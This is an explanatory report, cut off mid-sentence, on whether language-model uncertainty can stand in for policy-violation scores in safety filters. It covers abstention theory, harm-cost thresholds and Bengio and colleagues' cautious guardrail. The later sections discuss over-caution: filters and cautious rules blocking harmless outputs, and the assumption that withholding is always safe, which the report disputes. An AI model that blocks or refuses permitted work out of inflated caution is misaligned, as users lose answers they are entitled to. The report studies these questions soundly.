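# Can Model Uncertainty Stand In for Policy Violation in AI Safety Filters?

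## What a safety filter decides and what model uncertainty measures

A safety filter checks the text going into or coming out of a language model, here called the answering model, and decides whether it may pass. The filter is separate from the answering model and from anything that model learned in training about declining requests. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers building on Gemini models, defines safety filters as classifiers on Google's servers that evaluate both prompts and responses. A second Google guide, *Safety and content filters*, describes them as a barrier with no direct influence on the model's behavior. According to that guide, a filter that blocks a response empties the field that held the text and gives the model no feedback.

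A safety filter applies a written policy, and policies differ between services. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a video-game forum that might want to pick out posts about cheating and a product-review site that might want to pick out reviews that look fake. A policy violation is content that the rules of a particular deployment forbid, whether or not the content is true. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of filtering models, includes unauthorised copies of song lyrics and novels in its categories, and an exact copy breaks that rule more clearly than a garbled one.

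The usual tool for applying a policy is a harm classifier, or guard model, which is trained on labelled examples to predict whether content breaks the rules. OpenAI explains that developers of traditional classifiers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples, and that the classifier infers the rules from the labels without being given the policy's text.

Another approach needs no examples of harm. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model should abstain when it is unsure, and applies this to wrong answers, unanswerable questions and unsafe responses. The idea comes from classification, where C. K. Chow argued in 1970 that a classifier should make no prediction when it is too uncertain. The approach is attractive because the model already computes probabilities and nobody has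 to train a second model to judge the first.

### Four cases

The approach assumes that a model's uncertainty about the text it wrote roughly matches how likely that text is to break the policy. Everyday requests show that the two can differ.

| | Output acceptable | Output forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | A user asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" every time. | A user asks for the full words of a famous song still in copyright. The model reproduces them correctly every time. (Category: copyright) |
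| **Model unsure** | A user asks when a small-town library opened. The model gives one year, then another. | A user asks for a private person's home address. The model gives one address, then another. (Category: personal data) |

A filter that withholds every answer the model is unsure of would correctly pass "Paris" and stop the addresses, but it would also pass the lyrics and stop the library's date. Stopping the date may be sensible, since it is probably wrong, but no rule forbids it. How well such a filter enforces a policy therefore depends on how real requests are distributed across the table, which has to be measured.

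### From token probabilities to entropy

"Sure" and "unsure" are shorthand for patterns in a model's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, based on the prompt and the tokens already written, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

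Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that product. For an answer s to a prompt x,

NLL = −ln p(s | x) = −Σ ln p(token | x, earlier tokens).

The sum for the three-token answer is 1.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A high value means that the model gave its answer a low probability. Every extra token adds to the sum, so long answers look less certain than short ones. To correct for this, many researchers divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical support.

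Negative log-likelihood describes a single answer. Predictive entropy describes the spread over all the answers that the model might have given:

PE = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x), summed over every possible answer y.

Predictive entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few answers and high when many answers are about equally likely. Nobody can list every possible answer, so Tomani and colleagues estimate the entropy by sampling several answers from the model and averaging their negative log-likelihoods.

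That average treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), removes the difference by computing the entropy over meanings. The procedure samples several answers and then uses a language model to test whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that pass the test in both directions go into one group. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and

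SE = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups.

Suppose we sample five answers to the question about the library. Three give 1911 in different words, one gives 1908 and one gives 1923. The simplest version of the measure, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the answers, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first group contributes −0.6 × ln 0.6, or 0.31, and each of the others contributes −0.2 × ln 0.2, or 0.32. The total is about 0.95 nats. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and ln 5, about 1.61, if each had a different meaning.

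Published figures may not be comparable because papers use different formulas. The 2023 paper and Tomani and colleagues give a formula that averages −ln p over the groups, weighting each equally, which would give 1.24 for the library. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that this average is correct only if the groups are drawn in proportion to their probabilities, whereas the formula counts each group once. The later formula from Farquhar and colleagues weights each group by its probability.

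### What a single entropy figure mixes together

Wording is the easiest component to isolate. If the five answers about the library are all worded differently, their entropy is 1.61 nats when computed over exact wordings and 0.95 when computed over meanings. The difference of 0.66 comes entirely from the three ways of writing "1911". Farquhar and colleagues show the same effect in Llama 2 Chat 70B, which answered a question about a sector of the construction industry in several differently worded sentences that all meant "industrial". Token-based entropy flagged the answer as a likely fabrication, but semantic entropy did not. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When the same model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the procedure put the two in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

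The uncertainty that remains after accounting for differences in wording is usually divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that meets a language with little written material. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data would support a better forecast than 50%. In language, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from a vague question. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has more than one answer because there is more than one film, with asking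 who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. A model's answers might vary equally on both questions, and the entropy would then be the same.

There is a formula for the split. Total entropy equals the average entropy that remains once the model's parameters are fixed, plus the mutual information between the answer and the parameters:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ).

The same training could plausibly produce many different models. If every model spreads its probability across several answers, the uncertainty is aleatoric and falls in the first term. If each model strongly favors one answer but the models disagree, the uncertainty is epistemic and falls in the second term. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the second term has no workable estimator for systems the size of a language model, and uses a variance-based measure instead.

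Entropy computed from one model's sampled answers cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and researchers disagree on how to classify it. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* treats semantic entropy as aleatoric because the model's parameters are fixed. Farquhar and colleagues use it to catch answers that the model lacks the knowledge to give, and state that their analysis does not distinguish the two kinds. Both positions are reasonable because a model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over plausible guesses, and from outside that spread looks the same as the spread produced by a vague question.

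Some researchers think the two-way split suits language models badly. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the classical definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversation. It instead separates uncertainty into ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in sampling. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that introduces different sources of uncertainty in a controlled way. They found that families of methods fail in ways specific to the source, and that no single method handles every source. A more basic limitation for filtering is that none of these schemes accounts for policy rules. A policy may forbid an answer whether the question is vague, obscure or perfectly clear.

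### Whose uncertainty, and about what

A harm classifier also produces a probability, which is easy to misread. Google defines the probability in its safety ratings as confidence that content falls within a given harm category. In Google's sample response for developers, a blocked text has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity score of 0.43, which rates how bad the harm would be. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second sentence more severe.

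The classifier's uncertainty about the label is separate from its score. The classifier is nearly certain at a score of 0.95 and also at 0.05. The entropy of a yes-or-no label is about 0.20 nats in both cases, and it peaks at 0.69 when the score is 0.5. So a filter that blocked content only when the classifier was unsure would stop the borderline cases and let through the material that the classifier had most confidently identified as harmful.

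In the song lyrics example, five samples from the answering model agree, so its semantic entropy is 0. A competent harm classifier might give a violation probability of 0.95, and its uncertainty about that label would be 0.20. These three numbers measure different things, and "the model is uncertain" could refer to either the answering model's entropy or the classifier's uncertainty. Most confusion on this subject comes from treating those two as the same.

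### One word for several reasons

Terms for withholding answers are also used loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and examines it from three perspectives.

- **The query.** It may be incomplete ("What causes the symptoms?") or beyond what anyone could know, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050.
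- **The model.** It may know too little, as with the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, the survey's example of a person on whom a model has limited knowledge.
- **Human values.** The answer may endanger safety or privacy, or the query may treat the model as a person ("Can you promise to keep my secrets?").

Wen and colleagues' formal scheme uses separate functions to score whether the query has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. If any score is zero, the system withholds the answer completely, and the final label does not show which function caused this. The values score comes from human annotators or from a model that has learned human preferences, and does not depend on confidence. Wen and colleagues also warn that whether a query fits human values is difficult to model in terms of confidence.

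In this report, a system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is low, the answering model refuses when it declines a request itself, and the filter blocks when it stops content. Commercial systems do not always use these words the same way. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response ends with the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes, which this report would call a block. Google has separate codes for responses that ended because of harmful content, recitation of a source or sensitive personal data, but its list has no code for low confidence.

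Two studies looked at whether the reasons for refusing also differ inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of prompts. Each set has a request that the model cannot answer (typically because its subject is fictional), a similar request that it should not answer, and a harmless counterpart to each. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell the unanswerable prompts from their counterparts. When this probe was used to tell the forbidden prompts from their counterparts, its accuracy was 0.58 to 0.63 across six models, where guessing gives 0.50. Probes trained on the forbidden prompts reached 0.82 to 0.86 on the same task, so the activations did contain information that distinguishes forbidden prompts from harmless ones.

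Transfer in the other direction was much better, at 0.80 to 0.86. Son and colleagues infer that a mechanism common to both kinds of request first produces the decision to decline, and that later layers determine the reason. Itai and colleagues also found a partial overlap. When they weakened the internal signal tied to harmful requests, a small model that had failed to recognise a fictional film character named an actress who supposedly played her. Both teams used models of at most nine billion parameters, and Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, which excludes borderline requests. Even so, the low figure is evidence against using uncertainty as a stand-in for policy violation, because a probe trained to detect "don't know" was a poor detector of "not allowed" even though it draws on far more of the model's internal state than an entropy score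 does.

### Measuring a filter

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 10 break the policy. A filter withholds 20 outputs, of which 6 break the policy and 14 do not. Coverage, the share of cases that still get an answer, is 80%. Selective risk, the rate of bad outcomes among those answered, is 4 in 80, or 5%, compared with 10% without a filter. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable content that the filter blocks, is 14 in 90, or about 16%. Wen and colleagues call the corresponding measure for needless abstention the over-conservativeness score. These measures need to be read together because any filter can lower its selective risk by answering almost nothing.

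Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated harm classifier gives each of 50 outputs a 0.8 probability of violating policy, about 40 of them should violate it. If only 25 do, the classifier's probabilities are too high, although it may still correctly rank outputs by how likely they are to violate policy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how a score orders cases. It is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means bad cases tend to rank below good ones. The result depends on what counts as bad. Farquhar and colleagues count incorrect answers, while Tomani and colleagues count unsafe ones in their safety tests.

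The four outputs in the table show how much that choice affects the AUROC. Suppose the two confident outputs have an entropy of 0, the two guesses have an entropy of 0.95, and both guesses are wrong. If "bad" means wrong, the library's date and the home address both score above "Paris" and the lyrics, so the AUROC is 1. If "bad" means forbidden, the cases to catch are the lyrics and the address. The address ranks above "Paris", the lyrics rank below the library's date, and the other two pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

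## The rule for abstaining, with error and with harm as the loss

Like the AUROC, the decision theory of abstaining depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Its oldest result comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can either classify a pattern or decline to.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and abstaining has a cost of d. Answering is the cheaper choice when 1 − p is at most d, so the rule is:

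answer if p ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise abstain.

If the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the system should answer whenever it is at least 80% sure. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so the system should never abstain if the loss from abstaining is more than half the loss from a mistake.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rate of abstention. Suppose an operator lowers the required confidence from 80% to 79%. Each newly answered case has a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong, so the number of new cases gives the number of new errors. Adding up many such steps gives the whole error rate without checking any answers. This works only if the probabilities are right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow studied the case where the underlying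 distributions are fully known. When a system has to estimate its probabilities, separate thresholds for different classes can do better than Chow's single threshold.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule's general form, in which the system abstains when the expected loss of its prediction exceeds the loss from abstaining. The loss need not be a count of mistakes, so harm can replace error in the formula, but then a probability of harm must replace p, the probability of being right.

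### Choosing a risk level instead of a cost

In practice, d can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a human driver, where it is hard to say how many needless handovers are as bad as one driving error. One alternative is to choose an acceptable selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it. Another is to fix the coverage and minimise the risk, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in an earlier version of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call the bounded-coverage model.

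El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. One extreme is a classifier that must never be wrong. Suppose that one rule in a finite list labels every case correctly, but the learner does not know which. The learner discards every rule that mislabels a training example. On a new case, it answers if all the remaining rules give the same label and abstains otherwise. The correct rule is never discarded, so any answer the learner gives is correct.

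El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no error-free strategy can answer more cases than this one, and that the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee can disappear when the list of rules is infinite. Even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, some distributions of cases force an error-free learner to abstain every time.

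Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep neural networks. Their method takes a trained classifier and a score that ranks its predictions by confidence, then uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it classified every image. With abstention, its error rate stayed below 1% while it classified more than 78% of the images.

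They also described an ideal confidence score, which would always be lower for cases with higher loss. If the loss is error, this describes well how a model's confidence should behave. If the loss is harm, the ideal score would be lower for more harmful outputs, and there is no built-in reason for a model's confidence in its answers to follow that pattern.

### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), says a classifier can be at risk of error because an input is ambiguous or because it is novel. An input is ambiguous if the classifier cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and labels in the region around it. The classes may overlap there, perhaps because the data leave out a relevant feature, or the true relationship may be too complicated for the chosen type of model. An input is novel if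 it is too unlike the training examples. Causes of novelty include broken sensors, gradual changes in the data, and inputs designed to mislead the classifier.

Most ordinary classifiers estimate the probability of a label given an input, so they can detect when an input is ambiguous. They do not estimate how common the input itself is, so they cannot detect when it is novel. A model of the density of the training data can detect novel inputs but not ambiguous ones. Chow's rule uses only the label probabilities, so a classifier that follows it may confidently label an input unlike anything in its training data.

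Both kinds of rejection still aim to avoid wrong predictions. Hendrickx and colleagues define a perfect rejector as one that measures the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. For accurate bomb-making instructions, that distance is zero, so the rejector would have no error-based reason to reject them.

### Harm as the loss

Now let q be the probability that an output is harmful, where "harmful" means that it violates the policy the filter enforces. The filter can make two mistakes. It can block an acceptable output, at cost B, or pass a harmful one, at cost M. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − q)B and the expected cost of passing is qM. Blocking is cheaper when

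q > B / (B + M).

If a harmful pass is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. When M is much larger than B, the threshold is close to B/M. It is exactly B/M if every block carries a loss of B, even a block of harmful content, for example because each block interrupts the user.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives the same formula for any yes-or-no decision with unequal error costs, and reports that language models fail at such decisions without extra training. It is therefore safer to have the model or classifier supply a probability and to apply the threshold in ordinary code. Doctors have used the formula for decades. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease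 exceeds harm / (harm + benefit).

The costs are a policy choice. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned documents out of a system's search results, calls the cost ratio a "governance input" and uses illustrative ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20, which correspond to thresholds of 50%, 17%, 9% and 5%. Two services could use the same classifier, get the same probability that a document is malicious, and still make different decisions about it.

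A low threshold also explains why blocking under uncertainty can look like good practice. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), high confidence that an input is unsafe can trigger a block, and so can uncertainty about whether it is. With a 2% threshold, a filter blocks an output that the harm classifier gives a 30% chance of being harmful, even though the output is probably harmless. The classifier's uncertainty about harm leads to a block only because 30% is far above 2%. The answering model's uncertainty about its own answer does not enter the calculation.

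### Two answers on which the rules disagree

Suppose a model gives accurate instructions for building a bomb and, in another conversation, guesses the year a village choir was founded. The table applies Chow's rule with a loss of 0.2 for abstaining, and the harm rule with a loss of 1 for blocking a harmless answer and 50 for passing a harmful one.

| | Bomb instructions | Choir's founding year |
|---|---|---|
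| Confidence that the answer is right | 99% | 40% |
| Probability of harm | 90% | 0.1% |
| Chow's rule: expected cost of answering | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Chow's rule: decision | Answer | Abstain |
| Harm rule: expected cost of passing | 45 | 0.05 |
| Harm rule: expected cost of blocking | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Harm rule: decision | Block | Pass |

Adjusting the abstention cost d hardly helps, because Chow's rule gives the same two decisions for any d from 0.01 up to 0.6. To block the bomb instructions, an operator would have to set d below 0.01, and the system would then also withhold every other answer in which it was no more than 99% confident.

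A service may well want to withhold both answers, which it can do by adding the two expected losses. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for withholding any answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 10 for a harmful one, which keeps the ratio of 50 to 1 between a harmful pass and a block. The expected loss is then 0.01 + 9, or 9.01, for passing the bomb instructions and 0.60 + 0.01, or 0.61, for passing the choir's date. Both exceed the 0.2 loss from withholding. The combined rule still needs separate estimates of error and harm, and the reasons for withholding the two answers remain different. The service should tell a user who asked about the choir that the model has no reliable answer, and an operator would be wrong to record the request as a policy violation.

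### When a cutoff on uncertainty works

If a filter has no harm classifier and its only input is the answering model's uncertainty, u, its best rule is to estimate the probability of harm at each level of u and block wherever that probability exceeds the threshold. This is the same as blocking everything above a certain uncertainty if the probability of harm rises with u.

For example, suppose that 0.5% of a service's low-uncertainty outputs, 1.5% of its medium-uncertainty outputs and 6% of its high-uncertainty outputs are harmful. With a 2% threshold, the filter should block the high-uncertainty group and pass the rest. If the percentages were reversed, it should block the low-uncertainty group instead. If all three were the same, uncertainty would not help the filter decide what to block. Harmful outputs could also be most common at both low and high uncertainty, and the filter would then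 need two cutoffs.

AUROC is only a partial check on this condition. If the probability of harm never falls as uncertainty rises, the AUROC for harm is at least 0.5. But an AUROC above 0.5 does not show that the probability rises at every level.

Even when the condition holds, a cutoff on uncertainty can be very crude. If 6 of 100 high-uncertainty outputs are harmful, passing them all gives a loss of 300 and blocking them all gives a loss of 94. Blocking is correct if uncertainty is the filter's only information, but it withholds 94 acceptable outputs. A good harm classifier could identify most of the harmful outputs and pass most of the acceptable ones.

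Agreement with the full harm rule on every output is a stricter condition. It requires a harm probability above 2% for every output above the uncertainty cutoff and below 2% for every output below it. Franc and colleagues call a single number a "proper uncertainty score" if it contains enough information to construct the best rule for choosing which cases to answer. Entropy would meet that standard for harm if it ranked outputs in the same order as their probabilities of harm, but it ranks the choir's date above the bomb instructions.

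### What uncertainty can add to a harm score

Uncertainty could fail as a replacement for a harm classifier and still be useful next to one. The test is whether it still predicts harm once the classifier's score is known. In symbols, with s for the score, it asks whether

P(harm | s, u) differs from P(harm | s).

Suppose a classifier gives 2,000 outputs a score of 1.5%, and 30 of them are harmful. The classifier is well calibrated on this group, and a filter with a 2% threshold passes them all, for a loss of 30 × 50, or 1,500. Splitting the group by the answering model's uncertainty can reduce this loss. If the 1,000 more certain outputs include 5 harmful ones and the 1,000 less certain outputs include 25, the less certain half has a harm rate of 2.5% and the filter should block it. The loss falls to 250 for the harmful outputs that still pass plus 975 for the harmless outputs it blocks,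 or 1,225 in total.

If the two halves had harm rates of 1.2% and 1.8%, uncertainty would still predict harm but would not change any decision at this threshold. It might change decisions at a service with a threshold of 1.5%.

Uncertainty can pass this test whether it rises or falls with harm. Among outputs with the same score, confident instructions may be more dangerous than hesitant ones because they are more likely to work, and a filter could use this by being stricter with confident outputs. Uncertainty can also pass with an AUROC of 0.5 for harm overall, if it is informative among outputs with the same score. Conversely, uncertainty can predict harm across all requests because the model is less certain about chemistry and requests about chemistry are more often harmful, but it may add nothing to a classifier that already recognises the topic.

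This requirement is much weaker than the one for replacing the classifier, and an operator can check it with labelled outputs. The simplest check is to fit one model that predicts harm from the score alone and another that also uses uncertainty, then compare the losses from their decisions on new outputs.

### Uncertainty about the probability of harm

So far q has been a single number, but a filter's estimate of q may be uncertain. Consider two outputs. The first is of a familiar type, and experience shows that 1.5% of such outputs are harmful. The second contains an unfamiliar slang term, which has a 3% chance of referring to an illegal drug. If it does, the output has a 50% chance of being harmful. Otherwise, the output is harmless. The second output's average probability of harm is therefore also 1.5%.

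For a single decision, both outputs have an expected loss of 0.75 if passed and 0.985 if blocked, so the filter should pass both. The expected loss is proportional to q, so only the average of q affects it. That average already includes the possibility that the slang term refers to a drug, so adding a penalty because q is uncertain would count the same risk twice.

The spread does matter if the filter can get more information before it decides. Suppose it could get the meaning of the slang term, perhaps from the user or a human reviewer. In 97% of cases, the output would turn out to be harmless and the filter would pass it with no loss. In the other 3%, the filter would block it, with an expected loss of 0.5. The average loss would be 0.015, compared with 0.75 without the information, so getting the information is worthwhile if doing so adds a loss of no more than 0.735. There is no similar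 question to ask about the familiar output.

The spread can also matter over many decisions. If 1,000 outputs use the slang term in the same sense, there is a 97% chance that none is harmful and a 3% chance that about 500 are. Among 1,000 familiar outputs, about 15 will be harmful. The expected number is 15 in both cases. An operator who considers 500 harmful outputs more than 33 times as bad as 15 should treat the two cases differently, but the total loss is then not the sum of the losses from each output.

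### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Some researchers want a guarantee about the true probability of harm, not just a good average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose the most developed rule of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the result may be lower than the correct member's estimate. If it adopts the highest estimate instead, the true probability can be no higher.

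Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method weights them by their posterior probability, which is the probability of a theory after taking the data into account. Averaging over theories gives

P(harm | x, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | x, theory, data),

where x is the proposed action and its context. The first cautious rule picks the theory for which the product inside the sum is largest and uses that theory's probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this number is at least as high as the true probability once there are enough data, provided that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

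The second rule does not need that assumption, which rarely holds for a system in use. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The filter then blocks an action if the probability of harm is above the threshold under any kept theory.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the probability of harm under them is 0, 1% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.88%, so a filter that compares this average with a 2% threshold would pass the action. The first cautious rule picks the third theory, so the filter blocks the action. Under the second rule, the decision depends on α. If α is 0.05, the filter excludes the third theory and passes the action. If α is 0.01, it keeps the third theory and blocks the action.

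If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm at every time step. For 95% assurance when the true theory's prior probability is 1%, α has to be below 0.0005. A theory with a posterior probability of about 1 in 2,000 can then be enough to block an action.

The cautious filter resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free classifier, which answers only when all the surviving rules agree. But the filter abstains only when the disagreement is about harm and a plausible theory predicts too much of it. The theories could disagree about everything else, including whether an answer is correct, and the filter would still pass the output.

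### How the cautious rule performed

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. In each episode, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 steps. The agent sought high rewards, but if a reward exceeded a set limit, the agent "died" and the episode ended. The filter's job was to block choices that risked exceeding the limit. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the cautious rules with a filter that used the average probability of harm.

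The second cautious rule rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like the filter that used the average, though it sometimes had more deaths and less reward than that filter. The first rule was about as conservative as the second was with a low α. In this test, the cautious rules had no consistent advantage over averaging, which had no deaths when the threshold was low enough.

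The simulation also showed a problem with judging each action separately. When the threshold was 10%, agents often died even if the filter knew the true theory. An agent that took 25 actions with a 10% risk each would have a 93% chance of dying. At 2% each, the chance would still be about 40%. A threshold that is right for one output may allow more harm over a long conversation than an operator expects.

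### Over-caution and later work

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful, so they would keep triggering blocks. A language-model filter could have the same problem, because one can nearly always construct a story in which an ordinary answer leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues ask for a limit on how far the rule can overestimate harm, but do not have one.

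The rule also needs a system that can calculate the probabilities of theories and of harm. In a 2024 forum post with the same title as the paper, a co-author acknowledges that building such a system is the hard part and describes the paper as "basically maths plus some toy experiments".

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that the guarantee is void if the true theory is not among those the system considers, and that checking this assumption would require the kind of knowledge about the system's world model that the guarantee was supposed to replace. The first point is slightly too strong, since the paper explains that with independent data the posterior can still settle on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall could be badly wrong about harm, particularly if harm is rare in the data, so the objection to the harm guarantee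 stands.

Some of the same researchers later returned to averaging in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Their guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of harm) by a set amount. The prediction averages over different readings of an ambiguous safety rule, so a plausible reading under which the answer is dangerous raises the predicted harm but does not automatically block the answer.

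Comparing with abstention keeps the system from blocking an answer because of harm that would happen anyway. But log-odds measure relative changes, so raising the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and raising it from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70, even though the second increase adds 1,000 times as much expected harm. The 2026 paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which isn't true when someone asks what to do about an overdose. The paper says that situations where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

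Another response to over-caution is to give the system a better option than stopping. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a version of this idea, though not as a reply to the earlier paper. Its theoretical agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is also possible. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and potentially a lot to lose from trying something new. When its expected reward falls below a fixed level, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

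Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that, in a precise sense, a mentor will always be the first to do anything simple and unprecedented. The result assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors. The result also relies on the agent avoiding unfamiliar situations, which it does because its designers gave it a prior belief that they might be disastrous. The link between uncertainty and harm is therefore an assumption of the design.

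## Abstaining when the harm is a factual mistake

Uncertainty is most likely to work as a safety signal when the harm is the factual mistake itself. If a health service's rules forbid wrong medical advice, an answer breaks the policy exactly when it is false, so a good estimate of the probability of error is also a good estimate of the probability of harm. The clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

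### What semantic entropy was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to detect one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated claim is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their medical example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Sampling several answers exposes the problem because the answers disagree.

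They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception repeated in its training data or a systematic failure of reasoning. If all ten samples from a model repeat the same misconception, the entropy is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting incorrect answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These tests counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy isn't designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors were a major part of the models' errors, because the classifier could in principle have learned to detect consistent errors too and still did worse. That inference is reasonable for the models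 they used, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, provided the classifier was a good one.

Medical advice is often a paragraph long, and measuring a model's uncertainty about an answer of that length takes an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

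### Wrong answers with zero entropy

A good average does not show whether a health service can keep errors below, say, 5%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten to be open-ended). Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once with little randomness, then ten more times with more randomness so that semantic entropy could be computed. A language model marked the first answer right or wrong.

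They compared entropy with a correctness probe, which they trained on labelled answers to predict, from the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer, whether the answer will be right. For this kind of harm, the probe does the job of a harm classifier. A third score combined the two. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

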